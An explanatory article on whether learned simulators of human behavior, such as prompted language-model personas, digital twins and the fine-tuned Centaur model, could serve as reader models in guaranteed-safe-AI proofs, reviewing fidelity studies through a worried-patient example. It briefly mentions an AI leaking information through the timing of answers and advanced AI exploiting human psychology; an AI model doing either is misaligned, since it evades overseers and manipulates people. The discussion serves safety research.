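# Learned simulators of human behavior as models of readers in AI safety proofs

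## What does a safety proof about AI-generated text need from a model of readers?

A reader model is a mathematical description of how a person may think, feel or act after reading a text. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches to AI safety, want developers to prove, before an AI system's output takes effect, that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. When the output is a message, harm depends on what the reader does after reading it, so the proof needs a reader model.

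The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that describes three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The usual alternative is testing, which cannot cover every input. Nora Ammann, a co-author, compared the ambition to civil engineering in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ammann said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now put the chance of collapse for a particular bridge under a particular load below one in a million.

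Together, the three components decide whether a proposed action is carried out. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worked through the example of a self-driving car. A neural network takes in the camera images and proposes to accelerate and turn the wheel. The world model, here Newtonian mechanics, predicts where the car and nearby objects will be a few moments later. The specification rules out collisions and violent changes of speed. If the verifier finds that the predicted motion meets the specification, the car carries out the proposal; otherwise it slows down or pulls over. This check doesn't require proving anything about the inside of the neural network.

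Everything the verifier proves is about the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification can give a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. For the car, most of the assumptions are physics. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that even physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that AI's growing skill at proving theorems has done little to advance the harder work of modeling and specification. Psychology is even further from having a complete set of rules than those sciences.

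### Rules about wording and rules about harm

Some rules about text need no psychology. A developer can require that no message contain the words "stop taking your tablets", or that every message about a drug include a pharmacist's number, and a short program can check either rule by inspecting the text. In the online debate about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the framework pointed out that cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under some assumptions, without a predictive model of its users, and suggested that developers might similarly prove that an AI never communicates outside a trusted channel.

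Unlike a rule about wording, a rule about harm restricts events that happen after the reading, so a verifier can't check it from the text alone. For example, "Some people on this drug report muscle pain" is accurate and would pass any sensible rule about wording. After reading it, one person might phone the doctor, while another might stop taking the drug without telling anyone.

Suppose an assistant sends twenty messages to a person who is worried about a prescribed medicine, and the person can reply between them. The safety specification requires the probability that the person wrongly stops taking the medicine to stay below 1 in 1,000, where "wrongly" means without a medical reason that the prescriber would accept. This is a relatively easy specification to write about people, because it concerns a single physical act and there is a medical standard for judging that act. A specification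 against undue influence would first need a formal line between persuasion and manipulation. The limit on wrongful stopping covers any cause during the exchange, so the model has to describe the worries the person already has as well as the effect of the messages.

### Reader models and set-valued models

Write S for the set of states a reader can be in, T for the set of texts and A for the set of actions. A reader model is a function

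K : S × T → Δ(S × A)

where Δ(S × A) stands for all probability distributions over pairs of a next state and an action. For a reader in state s who reads text t, K(s, t) gives each such pair a probability. In the medicine example the state might record how strongly the person fears side effects, how far they trust the assistant, what they remember of earlier messages and whether they still take the tablets. The actions might include taking tonight's dose, skipping it, calling the pharmacist and typing a reply.

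A conversation repeats this step. The person begins in state s₀ and reads the first message, and K gives the probabilities of the next state s₁ and the action a₁. The assistant then writes its second message, taking any reply into account, and the process continues up to the twentieth message. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the probability of that whole conversation. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths on which the person wrongly stops gives the total that the verifier must show is below 0.001. The definition has to include the next state because otherwise the person would read every message as if it were the first, and the model could not represent alarm that builds up over several messages that are each harmless alone.

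A single distribution commits the modeler to an exact probability for every response, which is a great deal to claim about a stranger. A set-valued model commits the modeler to less:

F : S × T → subsets of Δ(S × A)

Here F(s, t) is a set of distributions that the reader might follow, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The simplest version lists only the possible responses (the person may take the dose, skip it or call someone), without their probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The verifier must assume the worst choice from the set at every step. The resulting guarantee is sound, meaning never more optimistic than the truth, as long as the real reader's distribution is always in the set.

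A wider set of probabilities is easier to defend but harder to use, because it raises the worst case the verifier must consider. If, after each of the twenty messages, the set allows a probability of wrongful stopping anywhere from zero to 1 in 25,000, the worst case for the conversation is at most 20/25,000, or 0.0008, and the assistant passes. If the upper end is 1 in 10,000 instead, the worst case is about 0.002 and the assistant fails, although nothing about the person has changed. If the set allows any probability, the worst case is that the person stops for certain, and the verifier must reject every assistant. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described the same problem in chemical screening, where a crude enough model of toxicity leaves every compound in doubt and the only safe advice is to synthesize nothing.

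### Levels 0 to 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a world model by how much assurance each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies their ranking to models of readers.

| Level | World model | Counterpart for readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; only what the AI has absorbed from its training data | An assistant that its developers test and release |
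| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that plays the worried patient |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A generator of causal accounts of why patients stop treatment, tested against published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An explicit model of fear, trust and memory that psychologists have checked part by part |
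| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract from physical law | A theory of reading derived from the physics of the brain |
| 5 | No model; the specification holds in every possible world | A rule about wording alone |

A proof about text can reach Level 5, but only if it doesn't address harm. Ammann considers Level 4 plausible for some hardware components, but nobody has a comparable model of a human being. A reader model for the medicine example would therefore have to come from Levels 1 to 3.

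The definition of guaranteed safe AI permits a Level 1 world model, since a trained neural network is a mathematical description and a verifier could in principle prove something relative to it. But a black box offers no reason to trust its predictions. The defender in the online debate made this point about a model trained to predict directly the variables that define harm. It would be easy to read off whether such a model predicts harm in a given situation, but one "may not trust it very much" without a learning-theoretic guarantee, which is a theorem limiting the errors a trained model can make on new cases. Level 1 is thus the weakest explicit world model on the scale, though the easiest to build with present-day language models.

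### People as the hard case

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest modeling people nondeterministically instead. In the terms used above, they would replace the exact distribution K with the set F. This keeps the guarantee sound in principle, but someone still has to construct F, and must know enough psychology to be sure that it contains the real response and to exclude most of the alarming ones.

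In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defense of the framework, one commenter asked for a sketch of how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set-valued model that leaves out no real behavior. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits and limiting the AI's output accordingly. This builds on Ammann's proposal to verify that a solution is both correct and unique, so that the AI can convey at most one bit by answering or declining to answer. The second commenter conceded that nobody knows good values for N and that an AI could leak more information through the timing of its answers. The scheme is also of little use to the worried patient, because twenty ordinary messages carry thousands of bits and an assistant limited to one bit cannot explain a side effect.

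Another dispute is over how much of the world a world model must represent. A skeptic in the debate over the original paper argued that predicting only the variables in the specification is as hard as predicting the whole world, because anything can influence those variables. The reply was that many specifications let the modeler ignore most of the world. Engineers, for example, can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake without modeling the earth's climate. Both sides have a point, but the medicine example favors the skeptic. Its specification contains one variable, whether the person wrongly stops taking the medicine, and that variable depends on trust, fear, memory and what a neighbor said that morning.

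Ammann largely accepts the limit. In a reply to critics, Ammann describes the framework as less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers averages those actions out, and as unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. Goldhaber, the other co-author in the podcast interview, preferred to say "not yet", and hoped that world models would spread from tractable fields such as power grids and software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, was frustrated that advocates exclude natural language when they argue that guarantees are feasible, then invoke current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. The complaint has some force, because Ammann's own reasons for containing advanced AI include its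 ability to exploit human psychology.

Funding has not shifted toward modeling readers either. ARIA, a British public research agency, started a program on these lines in early 2024. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives the original aim as showing that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA said it was changing course because its team had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities without a dedicated effort. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on mathematical tools and on cybersecurity, where a specification can often concern code alone.

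### Four requirements

A model used in a safety argument needs more than predictive skill. An article from the University of York on world models for autonomous machines adds requirements concerning assumptions, uncertainty, causal reasoning, operating boundaries and assurance evidence. For a reader model, the requirements amount to fidelity, inspectability, a stated domain of validity and a bound on the error.

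Fidelity is how closely the model's responses match those of the people it represents, whether individually, on average or across the whole distribution. The medicine example requires fidelity to the whole distribution, including rare responses. A simulator could reproduce patients' average worry perfectly and still miss the one patient in 500 who stops after the ninth message, a rate that alone makes the true risk twice the permitted level.

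Inspectability means that people can read the model's states and rules and compare them with what psychologists know. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann argued for it on the grounds that nobody can foresee how a black box will behave in situations unlike its training data. Labenz added that the world model and the AI it checks might fail in the same places. This is a particular concern with models of readers, since a simulated patient and an assistant may both be language models trained on much the same text. Goldhaber answered that the external model should represent the world in a different form, one that people can audit. Ammann still allows small neural networks as parts of a world model, though what anyone can prove about them is a separate question.

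A domain of validity specifies which readers, messages and period the model covers. It should be as specific as "adults who take a statin and receive messages in English of under 200 words", rather than just "people". It also includes the readers' starting state. Dickson argued that a proof about the real world needs detailed data on initial conditions. No assistant can measure how frightened a stranger is, but a set-valued model can begin from a range of states, provided that the proof holds for all of them. To limit the period, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. Ammann adds a runtime monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup when they diverge. For the worried patient, the monitor would have to react to early signs,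 such as replies to which the model assigned a very low probability, because the harm has already occurred by the time it detects that the patient has stopped the medicine.

Learned models most often lack the last requirement, a bound on the error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that are formally analyzable as well as predictive, and cites research in which the error introduced by simplification can be measured. Ammann's reply cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three imaginary springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound, though a wrong prediction in table tennis only loses a point. For a reader model, the error to bound is the model gap,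 ε, which is the largest difference, across all messages in the domain and all sets of responses, between the probability the simulator gives to a set and its true probability. If ε is 0.01 for a single message, a simulated risk of 1 in 10,000 from that message is compatible with a real risk of about 1 in 100. That is ten times what the specification allows for the whole conversation, and the remaining nineteen messages can add further errors.

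## How closely do prompted language models reproduce human responses?

The easiest way to build a Level 1 reader model is to instruct an existing language model to answer as a particular person, which requires no new training. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the person and asks a multiple-choice question. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so the researcher can either read off the probability of each option or sample one at random. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, and higher settings make less probable answers more common. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a thousand simulated respondents, which researchers call a silicon sample.

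The descriptions vary in detail. An "empty persona" contains no personal information and is used to see what the model answers by default. A demographic persona lists facts such as age, region, education, income and party. A richer prompt adds an interview transcript or a person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. A model prompted with one real person's own data is called a digital twin. To simulate an experiment, researchers include the text under study in some prompts, leave it out of others, and compare the answers. For the worried patient, the prompt might contain a medical history, some past remarks about side effects and the assistant's messages so far.

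### Individuals, averages and distributions

A simulator can match people's average response without matching the distribution of their responses, and it can match both without matching individuals. Suppose half of a group of patients rate their worry at 2 on a seven-point scale and the other half rate it at 6. A simulator that answers 4 for everyone gets the average right, but it misses every patient by two points and produces a very different distribution. A simulator that answers 6 for the first half and 2 for the second matches the average and the distribution but is wrong about every patient. The effect of a text, or treatment effect, is a difference between two averages, so a simulator can also predict it well without getting individuals right.

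Outside surveys, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that a simulation can match a group's behavior while getting individuals wrong. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, they filmed a shared office for a week and built simulated versions of five people who worked there. Which level matters for a safety proof depends on who is meant to benefit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for a patient drawn at random requires the right distribution over the whole population, while a limit that holds for each patient requires the right distribution for people in that patient's state. The second is much harder to check because each person reads a given message for the first time only once.

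### The early successes

Argyle and colleagues started much of this work in 2023. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how each had voted. The answers matched the real votes about 90% of the time, according to a summary by Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Did Synthetic “Polls” Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* This is less surprising given that the descriptions included party loyalty, and most Americans vote for their own party. In the same year, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used language models to rerun classic experiments, including Milgram's study of obedience. The models reproduced several of the human patterns, but the larger ones were far too accurate on general-knowledge questions that ordinary people get wrong. Later tests have found the same flaw.

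Researchers then used language models to predict the results of experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated the participants under each condition. The effects calculated from its answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, and human forecasters did no better.

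Park and colleagues simulated individual people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), they interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build agents. The agents' best-known result is 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalized. People don't repeat all their own answers when they retake the survey two weeks later, so Park and colleagues divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, the score is 85%. Agents given only demographic information scored about 70% on the same measure, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

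The GPT-4o results vary widely by question. The agents matched 33% of answers on whether the country spends too much or too little on space exploration, about what guessing among three options would give. They matched 89% on one question about the participant's family at age 16, a topic that a two-hour interview may well have covered.

### The Columbia mega-study

Both early twin studies, Park and colleagues' and the larger Twin-2K-500, tested their twins mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. To remove that advantage, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. They preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning that they recorded what they would measure before they collected the data.

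The participants came from the Twin-2K-500 panel and had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and susceptibility to known biases. Answering them took nearly two and a half hours on average. Peng and colleagues put each person's full set of answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and asked the resulting twin the new questions the person had just answered. They then repeated this with less information in the prompt.

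| Information in the prompt | Individual accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing personal | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model; random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

"Accuracy" here is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. Guesses near the middle tend to score well on this measure. If real answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always says 0.5 misses by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75, without any information about anyone. The full twins' score of 0.748 is therefore unimpressive, and comparing it with the empty persona's score is more informative. Giving the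 model more than 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy in predicting that person's next answer by 0.014 over the empty persona.

Correlation, unlike accuracy, measures whether the people who give higher answers have twins who give higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both people, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. In the real data for that question, full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

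That question was an exception. With an average correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation among people on a typical outcome. The interview-based agents did better on some questions. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 for opinions on spending to improve the conditions of Black Americans, but only 0.17 for space exploration. The gap between the two projects may come partly from the richness of an interview and partly from the familiarity of the survey. Nobody outside the first project can separate these two effects, because the transcripts are not public.

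The twins' averages were little better. Across the 164 outcomes, their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. If σ is the standard deviation of human answers, the twins' squared error is about (0.352σ)², or 0.12σ². The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so the twins did about as well as a sample of eight people, which Peng and colleagues round to ten. Sampling more people would keep shrinking the error, but adding more twins would not, because their error comes mostly from a shared bias in the model rather than from random sampling.

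The twins' errors may come from the limited information about each person rather than from the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model, XGBoost, on real answers to each new question along with the same personal data. Even when trained on 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, a respectable result for a method that needs no answers to the new question. But XGBoost's low correlation suggests that 500 answers don't contain much information about how a person will respond to something new. This is a problem for a reader model's starting state s₀, because an assistant knows far less about a stranger than the Columbia researchers knew about their panel.

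### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five patterns in the errors. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answers were on average closer to those of the empty persona than to those of the person it represented. The second is stereotyping. Full twins were closer still to the demographic personas, so the model apparently relied mostly on age, party and income and made little use of the other information. The third is a bias in representation, as the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

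The other two distortions concern what the twins answered, and both matter for an assistant that talks to patients. One is ideological. Twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. A simulated patient with these tendencies may trust a reassuring message from an AI more than a real patient would. The other is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and did not show some standard quirks of human choice, such as the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Patients who wrongly stop a medicine after reading about muscle pain have often misjudged a small risk, and a hyper-rational simulator will tend not to reproduce that mistake.

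The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected, in a classic version of the test that they could have learned from the published literature, but not in a new version. Success on textbook effects is therefore weak evidence of how well the twins reproduce responses to new messages. Experts also had trouble predicting the twins' behavior. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The human treatment effect fell within the range of uncertainty around their predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

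### Newer models

The mega-study's main results come from GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none beat GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT as a base for twins.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of group-level behavior, gives more reason to expect progress. Across 45 models, each doubling in size raised scores by a similar amount, and models with stronger knowledge-heavy reasoning tended to be better simulators. But even the best models had limited ability, and they did worse at simulating specific demographic groups. Standard alignment training, which teaches a model to give helpful and acceptable answers, also made models worse at representing diverse opinions.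 This makes sense, since a worried, stubborn or badly informed patient gives answers that this training teaches models to avoid.

By late 2026 researchers had tested much stronger models. Morris and colleagues, who work with the survey company Verasight, used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to forecast 14 US Senate races five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have memorized the results. For each state they drew 1,000 personas and extracted the probability that each would vote for either party. The forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), against 6.4 points for averages of real polls taken at the same time. They called 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls called 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the outcome, but the simulation did better than the report's title, which ends with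 "No," suggests.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), published in September 2026 by the Pew Research Center, another polling organization, was more critical. It compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter on the main comparison, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the synthetic respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

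A simple mechanism can produce both of Pew's patterns. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If every persona gives the most likely answer for its group, the simulation shows 100% support in the first group and zero in the second. Variation within each group disappears, and the difference between them grows from 20 points to 100. Morris and colleagues avoided this error by reading off probabilities, but their simulation made group differences too small, though it got the direction of most of them right. Whether a simulator exaggerates or understates group differences seems to vary with the model and the method, so an engineer would need to find out which it does before applying a standard correction.

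Overall totals can hide such errors. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an earlier test in which simulated approval of President Trump was only about four points off, while errors for some small subgroups reached 30 points. Stable results can also be inaccurate. A German team repeated a survey on plant-based meat over three weeks, with human participants and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research group's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the best method of generating synthetic respondents scored 0.86 for week-to-week consistency, nearly matching the human samples' 0.87, but agreement with the human answers averaged below 0.50 under almost every condition. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2, with a survey of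 420 Silicon Valley coders and developers and found that the synthetic answers were plausible but too similar to one another.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives the best recent figures on whole distributions. It compares a small specialized system with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by total variation distance, which is the largest difference, across all sets of answers, between the simulated and real shares of people whose answer is in the set. On new questions, the simulated distributions were close to the real ones by the standards of ordinary opinion research, with average distances of 0.033 for Opus 5.5, 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.047 for the specialized system.

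Total variation distance is also the model gap ε for a single question, and a gap of 0.033 is far too large. It is more than three times the gap of 0.01 that was enough to ruin the guarantee in the medicine example. Some of the 0.033 may be sampling noise in the human surveys, but ε is the gap for the worst message in the domain, which can't be smaller than the average. On held-out questions of a familiar type, the trivial method of assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole gave a distance of 0.056, and the specialized system reduced this only to 0.045.

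### Reading a text and reacting to it

Most of these tests measure what people already think, but a reader model has to predict how a text affects them. Defenders of simulation have their best evidence on this second task. The published version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Hewitt and colleagues, uses an archive of experiments covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments appeared in print only after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain success on those. In work by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 also reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on a second factor such as who is reading. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Anthis argues that rough methods have already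 produced promising results and that another year of work could improve them substantially.

Defenders can fairly add that the mega-study's task was different. Someone choosing between two health messages wants to know which works better on average, and errors that are the same for both messages cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. A simulator that portrays everyone as too trusting may still rank the messages correctly.

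But predicted effects can also correlate well with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If a simulator predicts every effect at three times its real size, the correlation is 1. Studies often find that simulators exaggerate effects. Cui and colleagues often got larger effects from GPT-4 than the original studies had found in people, and sometimes clear effects where the originals had found none.

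*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows that how closely responses match human ones depends heavily on the choice of model. In the human experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, and others also saw a label with an AI system's assessment, such as "Unverified" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each rating, Hoq and Weninger created a prompt containing the person's political affiliation, any available demographics, the headline and the label if there was one. They gave the prompts to three models at temperature zero and analyzed the answers the same way as the human ratings.

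| | Extra accuracy credited to headlines from one's own side over the other side's (points) | Share of variation in ratings linked to the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | about 0 | 16.8% |

The effects of politics and the label on GPT-5.2's ratings were close to their effects on people's. Politics had no effect on the ratings from Llama, by far the smallest model, while the label explained a share of the variation more than fifty times as large as it did for people. Even so, when Hoq and Weninger compared how much the label shifted ratings for each combination of headline, affiliation and label, Llama's shifts had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.2. A developer who looked only at correlations could have mistaken Llama for a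 passable model of readers.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to what a reader model must do, and GPT-5.2's result is encouraging. But the worried patient's case requires more than the experiment tested. Each participant saw the headlines either with labels or without, so the experiment didn't measure how labels changed any individual's mind. It also didn't test the spread of possible reactions, because at temperature zero a given prompt always yields the same rating. Finally, participants rated single headlines, whereas the patient reads twenty messages, can reply, and then acts on a decision about a medicine.

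Many researchers on both sides would accept a modest use of the method. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits human participants, recommend simulation for exploratory work that needs only the direction of an answer. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Australian university QUT, suggests that AI could help researchers decide where to use their scarce human resources. An assistant's developers could use a simulator this way to discard bad drafts of a message before any patient sees them. A safety proof requires more than this, because a simulator can predict the average effect correctly and still miss the one patient in 500 who stops taking the tablets.

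## Do models trained on psychology experiments simulate people better?

Chatbot training does not reward a model for making the choice that a particular person would make. Researchers can reward this directly by fine-tuning a language model, which means continuing its training, on records of what people did in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the best-known model trained this way, and describes it as able to predict and simulate people in any experiment that can be expressed in words. If that were also true of reading, Centaur would be an obvious candidate for a Level 1 reader model.

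### How Centaur was built

Binz and colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each participant's session as a text containing the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, the key they pressed and any feedback. In one experiment, the text describes a tree by its leafiness and branchiness, then records that the participant declined to plant it and that planting it would have earned 50 points.

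The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Binz and colleagues froze all of them and added small trainable components called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the original network multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, L₁ has eight columns, and L₂ has eight rows. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters have 0.15% as many parameters as the base model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

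The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, counted only Centaur's predictions of human choices, not its predictions of the instructions or the next picture on the screen. Centaur therefore learned to predict a person's next response from everything earlier in the session, including that person's previous responses.

### The headline results

Binz and colleagues scored the forecasts by negative log-likelihood. If a model gives probability p to the choice the person made, it scores −ln p. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% (a random guess between two options) scores 0.69, and 1% scores 4.6. The researchers averaged the scores over all choices, and lower is better.

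| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialist cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Each specialist model is a formula that psychologists devised for one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. Centaur's 0.44 in the first row means that it typically gave the choice the person made a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialists. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one experiment. The other rows come from experiments outside the training data, though the first two of these are variations on tasks within it. The specialist models had to reuse settings fitted to the most similar training experiment, which helps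 explain the poor 0.98. Logical reasoning is the most demanding test because Binz and colleagues deliberately kept all such experiments out of Psych-101, but fine-tuning still improved predictions there.

These are good results, but errors in predicting rare responses barely affect an average of this kind. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 stops taking a medicine after a certain message and a model predicts a chance of one in 10,000. Its average score will be about 0.0014 worse than a perfect model's, a hundredth of what Centaur gained from fine-tuning.

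### Forecasting a person and behaving like one

The scores above measure predictive performance, which is how well a model forecasts a person's next response given that person's real earlier responses. Generative performance is how human-like the model's behavior is when it runs on its own earlier responses instead. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) uses a simple example to show how much the two can differ.

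In a reversal task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For the first 50 trials, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20% of the time. Then the odds swap without warning, and people change machines several trials later. A "repetition model" ignores rewards and assigns probability 0.99 to the participant repeating their last choice. If an idealized person picks machine 1 for 55 trials and machine 2 for the remaining 45, the model favors the correct choice on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. Its average score is about 0.06, which is excellent. When it generates its own choices, it usually stays with the machine it started on, and the timing of any switch is unrelated to the payouts.

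The worried patient poses the same problem. If someone has taken a tablet every night for a year, a model can forecast each night well by assuming it will be like the last. That forecast fails only when the patient's behavior changes, which is the case that matters. A verifier also relies on generative performance, because it works through whole conversations that the model produces without any real patient's replies. A model whose probabilities were exactly right after every possible history would pass both predictive and generative tests. But a predictive test covers only histories that real people produced, and small errors can lead a model running on its own output into histories that nobody produced, where its forecasts have never been checked.

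Binz and colleagues did run Centaur alone on three tasks. In one, the two-step task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, others plan using their knowledge of how the task works, and many do a mixture. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same spread of strategies, which is evidence that it matches the distribution of human behavior as well as the average.

The dispute is over the horizon task, in which participants play short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices in each game, and participants then make either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the less familiar machine makes sense because participants can use what they learn in later choices. People do this, and they choose the better machine more often as the game goes on.

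Binz and colleagues compared average rewards, which were 54.12 for Centaur and 52.78 for people, and found them statistically equivalent within a margin of three points. They also estimated an "information bonus", the extra value a player seems to place on an uncertain option, and found similar levels in Centaur and people. Namazova and colleagues replayed the games of the 31 participants in the original study and measured how often the free choices went to the machine with the higher true average, for each game length and number of choices left. Centaur did not reproduce the effect that game length had on people, and it did not improve during the game as people did.

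Both findings can be correct, because a player who explores early and then settles on the better machine may earn the same average as one who picks the worse machine at a steady rate throughout. The similar information bonus is harder to reconcile with the failure, although the overall level of exploration doesn't show whether it comes at the right time. Namazova and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a reader model because psychologists designed the horizon task to detect how behavior changes with the situation, and a verifier needs to know how a reader's behavior would change with the message.

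Their other tests were also unfavorable to Centaur. In the reversal task, it forecast choices better than Llama but reversed more weakly when it ran alone, and in some runs it never changed machines. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning formula, not from people. Centaur was not trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. It made far more errors than people on this test, and a specialist model beat it at both prediction and generation.

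### Shortcuts in the choice history

Other critics asked what information Centaur uses to make its forecasts. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task description but kept the participant's earlier choices, and Centaur still beat the specialist models. When they removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than the specialist models on some tasks. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

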